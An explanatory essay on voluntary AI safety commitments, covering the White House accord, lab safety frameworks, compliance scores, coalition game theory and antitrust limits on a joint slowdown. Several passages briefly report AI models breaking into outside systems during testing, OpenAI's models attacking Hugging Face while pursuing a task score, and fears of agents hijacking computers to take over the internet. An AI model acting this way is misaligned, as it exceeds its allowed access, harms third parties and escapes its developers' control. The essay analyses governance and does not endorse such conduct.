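The newest American pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. It came after several labs admitted that their models had broken into outside systems during testing. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers: controls on the models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor to assess them, and an independent board committee to oversee everyone involved. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no legal duties.

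It also had no dates until December, when the White House published some. Each company agreed to set up its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to" hold a meeting of the board committee. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet its own deadline by signing a contract with an auditor on 31 December.

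In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center thought only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between labs would reduce the risks. Dario Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg, who disagree about most AI rules, both described the accord as a start.

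In early December, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia also signed the ten Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* quotes the aim of "a human-centred approach" to AI. It would be hard to prove that a company had broken that promise.

### Scores for the White House commitments

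The most systematic check is by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders red-team its models. They then searched the documents that each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. A company got one point for an indicator if these documents showed that it had done what it promised, and zero otherwise.

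The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed less than six months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. Membership may have helped, but these were also large companies that published a lot about their models, which raised their scores.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average score was 17%. The three indicators were security practices for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff had access. The 16 companies earned eight of 48 possible points, and eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, earned none.

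These figures probably understate how well companies protected their weights. A company has good reason to hide its security measures from thieves, and only the commitment on public reporting required it to publish anything. Some of the 16 companies hardly develop models, so the promise didn't suit them. But a zero is still a problem for anyone relying on the promise, because the public can't tell whether the company was careful or careless. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments specify what would count as evidence of compliance. They also noted that a high score doesn't show that the pledge changed a company's behaviour, since the company may have planned to do the same things anyway.

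The scores are now two years old, and later reviews are not encouraging. In its December 2025 safety index, the Future of Life Institute graded companies' practices more broadly and gave none better than a C+. In July 2026 another outside review found that the leading companies had "quietly backed away" from some safety protocols, according to Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026).

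### Late and missing reports

The best-known lapses concern deadlines and publications, because outsiders can see when a document fails to appear.

| Date | Company | What happened | Its explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Three of four leading labs | Had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute the access before release that they had agreed to in 2023 | Not reported |
| March 2025 | Google | Released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before publishing a safety report on it | The release was experimental |
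| April 2025 | OpenAI | Released GPT-4.1 without a safety report | GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model |
| May 2025 | xAI | Missed its own deadline for a final safety framework, which it published in August | None at the time |
| July 2025 | xAI | Released Grok 4 about six weeks before publishing a safety report on it | None at the time |

The first row comes from a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

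Google's case is more serious than OpenAI's. OpenAI had a reasonable defence under the White House wording, because GPT-4.1 was not its most powerful model. Google's excuse that its release of Gemini 2.5 Pro was experimental was weaker, because this was its best model and the public could already use it, so the label did nothing to reduce the risk. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, while Google said it was meeting them.

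xAI did publish a draft framework in time for the Paris summit, but the draft applied only to future models. It promised a final version within three months and took about six. By then it had already released Grok 4, its most capable model at the time.

A late report may matter less than an ignored warning. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts a New York Times report published on the day of the White House accord. The newspaper reported that staff had warned OpenAI's leaders about safety months before the company's models broke into other organisations' systems, and that the leaders had dismissed the warnings. A scorecard based on public documents could not have detected those dismissed warnings.

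### Promises that depend on rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, to say that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists four conditions. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed. It would also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than its rival's.

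Fortune (2025) reported that the clause was among the changes that drew criticism. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical reading of the policy, also argued that it wasn't much of a commitment because it didn't specify how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked. OpenAI is not publicly known to have used the clause. In 2026 it published a separate document on how it complies with Californian and European law, but said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

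Google DeepMind took a similar position two months before OpenAI. It wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the safety measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones, but it didn't attach conditions like OpenAI's.

Anthropic originally promised much more. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic replaced that approach on 24 February 2026, the day Pete Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum over military uses of Claude, though there is no sign that the two were connected.

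Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", but it promises to stay in line with them when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

For some risks, Anthropic's own promises are much weaker than what it recommends for the whole industry. If a model could replace the rare experts needed to design a new biological weapon, Anthropic says every developer of such a model should make a strong case that even a well-funded group couldn't steal it or reliably get around its safeguards. That would probably require security good enough to stop most operations by the best state hackers. On its own, Anthropic promises to apply protections at least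 as strong as its existing ones to a wider range of uses. It also promises to identify the most worrying ways such a weapon could be made and to give policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to them early. For simpler chemical and biological weapons, it expects to keep meeting the industry-wide standard but doesn't guarantee this.

Anthropic also now requires itself to publish risk reports that explain why it believes the benefits of its models justify the dangers. It aims to have credible outsiders review the reports. It sets public safety goals too, but calls these "not hard commitments".

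OpenAI's clause lets it lower its safeguards when a rival is careless. Anthropic's clause gives rivals a better incentive because it requires Anthropic to raise its safeguards when they are careful, but its baseline promise is weaker than the one it replaced.

### Whether such clauses are reasonable

Anthropic argues that the public cares about the total risk from all developers. If a careful lab paused while others carried on, the careless ones would set the pace, and the careful lab would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. An unconditional promise could therefore make the world less safe. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change at Anthropic, also thinks making such specific commitments was a mistake. A lab that expects to break a promise under pressure is at least more honest if it says so beforehand.

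Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", and no rival had forced it to choose when it gave up its pledge to pause. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the company had abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. People who joined or trusted Anthropic because of that promise have a fair complaint.

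The other objection is that every lab can cite another's weak safeguards to justify lowering its own. If OpenAI lowers its safeguards because of a careless rival, Google can cite both. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the rival doesn't prevent this, since it is easy to be slightly more protective than a very careless lab. Its condition about overall risk also gets easier to meet as the rival gets worse, because once a dangerous model is available to everyone, a second one may add little risk.

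That reasoning works best for misuse, because a terrorist who can already get help from one model gains less from another. It works badly for accidents, such as a model escaping its developer's control. Each careless lab adds a new chance of disaster, so a rival's carelessness doesn't justify a lab's own. If every lab with weak safeguards had an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, five such labs would create a risk of about 9.6%.

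The clauses would be easier to defend if someone other than the lab decided when they applied. OpenAI judges whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, and Anthropic judges whether its rivals are careful enough. Both have a commercial interest in the answer. Anthropic says third parties should ideally decide whether each developer's safety case is adequate.

### Quiet lapses and open departures

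Several frontier labs have fallen short of the White House or Seoul commitments, but none is known to have publicly withdrawn from them. It has been much more common for a lab to miss a deadline, publish a report late or interpret a promise narrowly while still claiming to support it than to announce that it no longer accepts the promise. In March 2025 Anthropic removed the White House commitments from a page on its website without announcing it. After the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, noticed the change, Anthropic said that it remained committed to them.

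The clearest open departures have been changes to a company's own policy, such as Anthropic's in February 2026. Anthropic and the other Seoul signatories had promised not to develop a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds, but each company chose its own thresholds and could revise them. A lab can therefore weaken its Seoul commitment without formally breaking it, and remain a signatory.

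Quiet lapses are probably even more common than they appear, because outsiders rarely learn that a lab skipped a test or never introduced a security measure. Labs have had little reason to withdraw openly from the commitments when vague wording lets them stay and nobody penalizes them for lapses. California's SB 53 may change that for the largest labs, which since January 2026 have risked a fine for breaking their own safety plans.

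## Could a joint commitment survive one lab leaving it?

Labs can easily keep their existing commitments because these require little. A promise to slow down AI development would be much harder to keep. Each lab that slowed down would lose sales and perhaps its lead, while a lab that carried on would benefit equally from the lower risk of catastrophe without those losses. Economists have studied agreements with this problem for decades, first among companies that fix prices and then among governments that cut pollution.

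### When an agreement holds

In *On the Stability of Collusive Price Leadership*, Claude d'Aspremont and colleagues (1983) called a cartel stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Leaving is tempting because members hold back production to keep prices up, while an outsider can sell as much as it likes at the same high price. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Scott Barrett (1994) applied the test to treaties, since no world government can make a country stay in one.

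Suppose five labs are considering a safety measure. Adopting it lowers a lab's own payoff by 3, but each adoption raises every lab's payoff by 1, including the adopter's. If *n* labs adopt it, each adopter gets *n* − 3 and each of the other labs gets *n*.

| Labs taking part | Each participant gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | (none outside) |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 |
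| 1 | −2 | 1 |
| 0 | (none inside) | 0 |

The labs do better if they all take part than if none does. But a lab that leaves saves 3 and loses only the 1 it got from its own measure, so it always ends up 2 better off. Once one lab leaves, the others have the same reason to follow, and they keep leaving until every lab has 0.

The labs can avoid this by agreeing that nobody has to do anything unless all five take part. A lab that leaves then releases the other four as well, and gets 0 instead of 2. This also gives every lab a veto, which the most reluctant one can use to demand weaker terms.

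If four labs are enough to sustain the agreement, four stay in and get 1 each, while the fifth stays out and gets 4. None of the four wants to leave, because that would end the agreement, and the fifth would get only 2 by joining. The labs together get 8 instead of the 10 they would get if all five joined, but the agreement doesn't depend on the fifth. Each lab would rather be the one outside, though, so they could spend a long time waiting for each other to sign.

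A threshold of four is also more credible than a threshold of five. If a lab left the five-lab agreement, the remaining four could still gain 1 each by continuing, and a lab that expected them to do so would leave. If one of the last four left, the other three would gain nothing by continuing, since the burden and the benefit to each would both be 3, so their threat to stop is credible.

The Montreal Protocol on ozone had both a threshold and a penalty. It took effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the regulated chemicals, had ratified it. It also restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out. In the example, any penalty above 2 would bring in the fifth lab.

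Barrett's main finding was that treaties in his models attract many members mostly when they add little to what those members would have done anyway. When cooperation could achieve a lot, countries are also more tempted to leave the work to others, and few join. A long list of signatures may therefore mean that the signatories had to change little.

### Fast followers, open weights and uncertain benefits

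In the example, the fifth lab does not harm the other four. But a fast follower, which builds something nearly as good soon after the leaders do, can take their customers while they hold back. If each of the four loses more than 1 this way, they are better off with no agreement. The losses also grow over time, so an agreement that could survive six months with a follower might not last two years.

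An open-weight developer that leaves can destroy almost all of the commitment's benefit. If four labs train their models to refuse to help with biological weapons and the fifth releases the weights of an equally capable model without such safeguards, the four still give up 3 each for almost nothing in return. Precautions against accidents keep more of their value when one lab leaves.

As uncertainty about the benefits grows, a partial agreement stops being worthwhile before a complete one does. Suppose each adoption has a 70% chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth nothing. Four labs can then expect a benefit of 2.8 for a cost of 3 and should give up, while five can expect 3.5 and should carry on. But a lab that honestly puts the chance at 50% expects only 2.5 even if all five take part. If the agreement needs all five, that lab's estimate is enough to end it for the others.

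In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Dannenberg asked groups of ten people to give up money to prevent a simulated catastrophe. Most groups succeeded when they knew exactly how much they had to contribute, but they fell short when they knew only a range. Labs face the harder version of this problem because nobody knows how capable a model must be before a mistake in training it becomes catastrophic.

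### Responsible Care

The chemical industry tried a joint commitment without penalties. In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A few years later, the main American chemical association launched Responsible Care, a programme that required the association's members to adopt codes of practice on matters such as pollution and emergency planning. But in the early years no outsider had to check that members did so, and the association did not expel those that didn't.

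*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with other chemical companies, using federal data on toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members. This could partly be because heavier polluters were more likely to join. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) tried to correct for this by comparing members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, and estimated that membership increased toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. Some companies may have treated the programme's good name as a substitute for cleaning up, though emissions data can't show their motives.

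Programmes with penalties or outside audits have a better record. Lenox and Jennifer Nash (2003) compared four trade associations' programmes and found that a credible threat of expulsion helped keep the heaviest polluters from joining for the sake of appearances. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash (2005) found that American plants certified under ISO 14001, an environmental standard that requires outside audits, complied better with air-pollution law. The auditors check how a plant manages its pollution, not how much it emits, so even a fairly weak audit seems to help.

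In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2010) found that companies were more likely to keep a promise to police themselves if regulators were watching them closely. All of these researchers could use pollution or inspection records that the government already collected. No such records exist for how carefully labs train their models, so a version of Responsible Care for AI could fail for years before anyone noticed.

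### The proposal to pace the frontier

Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading labs, including Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement about slowing down. They wrote that each company was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off.

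In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for the plan he proposed on 12 September: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face during testing. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of AI agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023 because researchers could not have learned much from the models of the time. He thought they now could, and that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger.

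His plan has three steps:

- Each lab lets a team of outside evaluators work inside the company, with access much like an employee's.
- Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance without checks.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and with China in particular.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman called them a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He also accepted that slowing down would have a downside. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) quotes him as writing that AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be". Elon Musk and Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis also responded favourably.

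Mark Zuckerberg pushed back on calls for an AI slowdown, although Meta's chief scientist had signed the July statement. He argued that nobody wants an AI agent that ignores its instructions, so labs already have "a strong natural incentive" to make their models safe, and that they are legally liable if they don't (Kitson, *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls*, 2026). He also argued that a worried company can pause by itself (Reuters, *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown*, 2026). OpenAI had done that in July, when it stopped training its models after the attack on Hugging Face.

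If Zuckerberg is right, acting together has little benefit and the agreement isn't worth its drawbacks. His argument works best for failures that annoy customers, and less well for the Hugging Face attack, where the victim was another company and the models were trying hard to get a good score on the task OpenAI had set them. Customers won't necessarily punish a lab for harm to somebody else.

A lab that is behind also has reason to distrust a slowdown proposed by one that is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public, and asked whether the industry should police itself at all. Amodei wrote that coordination would let labs do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which appeals more to the leader than to a lab trying to catch up. Anthropic's decision to accept the evaluators whether or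 not its rivals did is better evidence that he means it.

Less than three weeks after the essay, Meta and the labs that had welcomed it signed the White House accord. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force, but the accord asks for controls and audits and sets no limit on speed. Meta, the lone dissenter on the harder promise, was willing to make this easier one, which is roughly what Barrett's result would predict.

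Amodei thinks competition can lead labs to adopt some safety measures without any agreement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. He says those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. In the example, a lab will adopt a measure whatever the others do if the measure's cost is less than 1 after subtracting such gains. Competition may lead labs to publish risk reports or admit evaluators, but it is unlikely to make them slow down, because a lab that did so would be giving up the lead that helps it attract recruits and customers.

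Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects more harshly that Anthropic draws its rivals into a faster race for capability as well as a race for safety. Amodei admits that a leading company has more influence on safety and also accelerates the field.

### Checking that labs comply

A lab can stay in the agreement and secretly drop the safety measure. In the five-lab version, a lab that does this gets 4 instead of 2, but it gets 0 if the others find out and abandon the agreement. It therefore does better on average by cheating unless the chance of getting caught is above one half. An agreement that tolerates an outsider needs better inspectors. With four labs taking part, an honest member gets 1 and a secret cheat gets 3, so the chance of getting caught has to be above two-thirds.

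The evaluators in Amodei's plan would have desks, access badges and company laptops. They would check whether the lab follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and study both its training methods and its finished models. Such an evaluator might hear about an ignored warning or a skipped test that would never appear in a published report. Anthropic's evaluators had started work by November.

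Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. But a bank supervisor can legally order the bank to change what it does, while an evaluator who works by agreement with a lab can only report, and depends on the lab for access. Evaluators are also less useful until somebody decides what they should measure. Checking whether a lab tested a model before release is fairly easy. To enforce a speed limit, evaluators would need an agreed way to measure how fast AI is improving and how much of the work the AI is doing itself.

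Amodei's ideas for agreements between governments face the same difficulty, and he ranks them by feasibility. He considers a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons the most realistic, testing before release harder, and a limit on how fast AI systems may improve themselves harder still. Labs would probably find these commitments difficult in the same order.

### The antitrust problem

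American law discourages competitors from agreeing to hold back a product, though it encourages countries to join pollution treaties. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a plain agreement among competitors to limit output as illegal almost automatically, but they weigh the good and bad effects of joint research or technical standards. In June, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated, verified pause.

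Amodei wrote that the government did not have to take part in the labs' talks but should "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law to start giving the public more confidence in its safety work.

Six days after the essay, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) in a federal court in California. They want to represent everyone who pays for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok. They claim that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, which gave subscribers less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They object to private agreements that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to a lab slowing down on its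 own or to labs asking Congress for rules or an exemption.

The antitrust argument against a joint slowdown is stronger than it may sound to someone worried about catastrophe. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that engineers who competed on price would design unsafe structures. The Supreme Court refused to consider that defence and said that only Congress could decide that competition was bad for safety. A lab that defended a joint slowdown by saying that competition makes AI dangerous would be making a very similar claim.

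The subscribers may still have trouble proving an agreement. In *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, Stan (2026) notes that they built their complaint from the companies' public statements. A plaintiff finds it suspicious when several executives praise an essay on the same day, but each of them could have liked the idea for his own reasons. It may also be hard to show that anything slowed down, since Amodei wrote in November that everything was happening faster. In *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence*, Constantin (2026) observes that Zuckerberg's reasons for staying out closely match the subscribers' case against the others. The law thus gives the dissenter a respectable reason to refuse, while the labs that cooperate face legal costs.

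Anthropic and OpenAI are talking about different things when they disagree over the waiver. Altman is right that a lab can let evaluators in, publish risk reports or pause its own training without anybody's permission, and Amodei is right that a joint limit on speed is legally dangerous. The threshold that the example depends on increases that danger, because "we will slow down if three of you do" is an offer to make an agreement.

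The request for an antitrust waiver has met resistance. Senator Josh Hawley told a Senate hearing that "there is no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate free of antitrust law. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose another way to structure safety talks. Lawyers have long been wary of exemptions because companies allowed to discuss one subject can easily move on to prices.

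Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, thinks the labs have more room to coordinate than the argument over a waiver suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). A company can already describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether officials would challenge it. A separate law reduces the damages courts can award against companies that register joint research or standard-setting with the government. Both options would help labs share information about dangerous behaviour or write a common test. They would help less with a slowdown, because a favourable letter from the Justice Department doesn't stop subscribers from suing.

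A law requiring every lab to slow down would avoid the problem, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy and companies may lobby for one together. It would also bind Meta. Amodei's November essay proposes federal legislation along these lines, covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and the pace of AI development generally.

An American law would still leave Chinese labs outside. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so an international deal is probably necessary. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, then negotiate. Amodei thinks that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, and that chip controls can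 protect enough of a lead to allow reasonable caution. They disagree mostly about how long the safety work will take. If Amodei's extra year or two is enough, the United States may be able to ignore an outsider that far behind, but not if the work takes ten years.

### Room for a lab that wants to do more

An agreement can survive a lab refusing its terms without leaving room for a lab that wants stricter ones. The table gives a rough judgement of each design on both counts, along with its legal risk in the United States.

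| Design | One lab refuses or leaves | One lab wants to go further | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each lab makes its own promise, as with Anthropic's evaluators | The other promises stand, though competition may wear them down | Free to | Low |
| Each lab promises to match its rivals | Other labs may lower their standards too | Free to, and may pull others up | Uncertain |
| Joint slowdown that needs every lab | Collapses | Free to be slower, unless the terms are also a maximum | High |
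| Joint slowdown that needs most labs | Survives if the outsider does limited harm | Free to be slower, unless the terms are also a maximum | High |
| Shared safety standard with outside audits and expulsion | Survives, and the dissenter loses the right to say it meets the standard | Free to | Moderate to low |
| Federal minimum standard | Still binds the dissenter | Free to, and states can require more | Low |
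| Federal standard that overrides state laws | Still binds the dissenter | Free to, but states can't make others follow | Low |

A shared standard with audits is probably the best the labs could do without Congress. It wouldn't need Meta's consent, and customers or insurers could ask why Meta hadn't met it. But losing a label is a mild penalty for a company with billions of users, and auditing the other labs wouldn't protect them from a dangerous model that Meta released. A standard like this suits testing, security and incident reporting, where each lab's precautions have some value on their own. A slowdown needs a law or a threshold, because its value depends heavily on what the remaining labs do.

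The two federal designs treat a stricter lab the same way, but only the minimum standard lets a state require a tougher practice of everyone. Anthropic's leaked October draft would have blocked much of this state action. Six weeks later Amodei wrote that a federal bill should be "primarily" a minimum standard and that states should be free to go further "in most areas". He also wanted companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obey the new law. How much his change of position matters depends on the areas in which states could not go further.

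A lab that does more than an agreement requires can still break it if the extra measures burden the other members. When Microsoft switched on Do Not Track by default, the lost revenue fell on advertisers, and they withdrew. A lab that slows its own training or invites in more evaluators bears most of the burden itself, so its partners have little reason to object. They would have more reason if the agreement required every member to match the strictest one, because a single cautious lab could then tighten the requirements for the whole industry.
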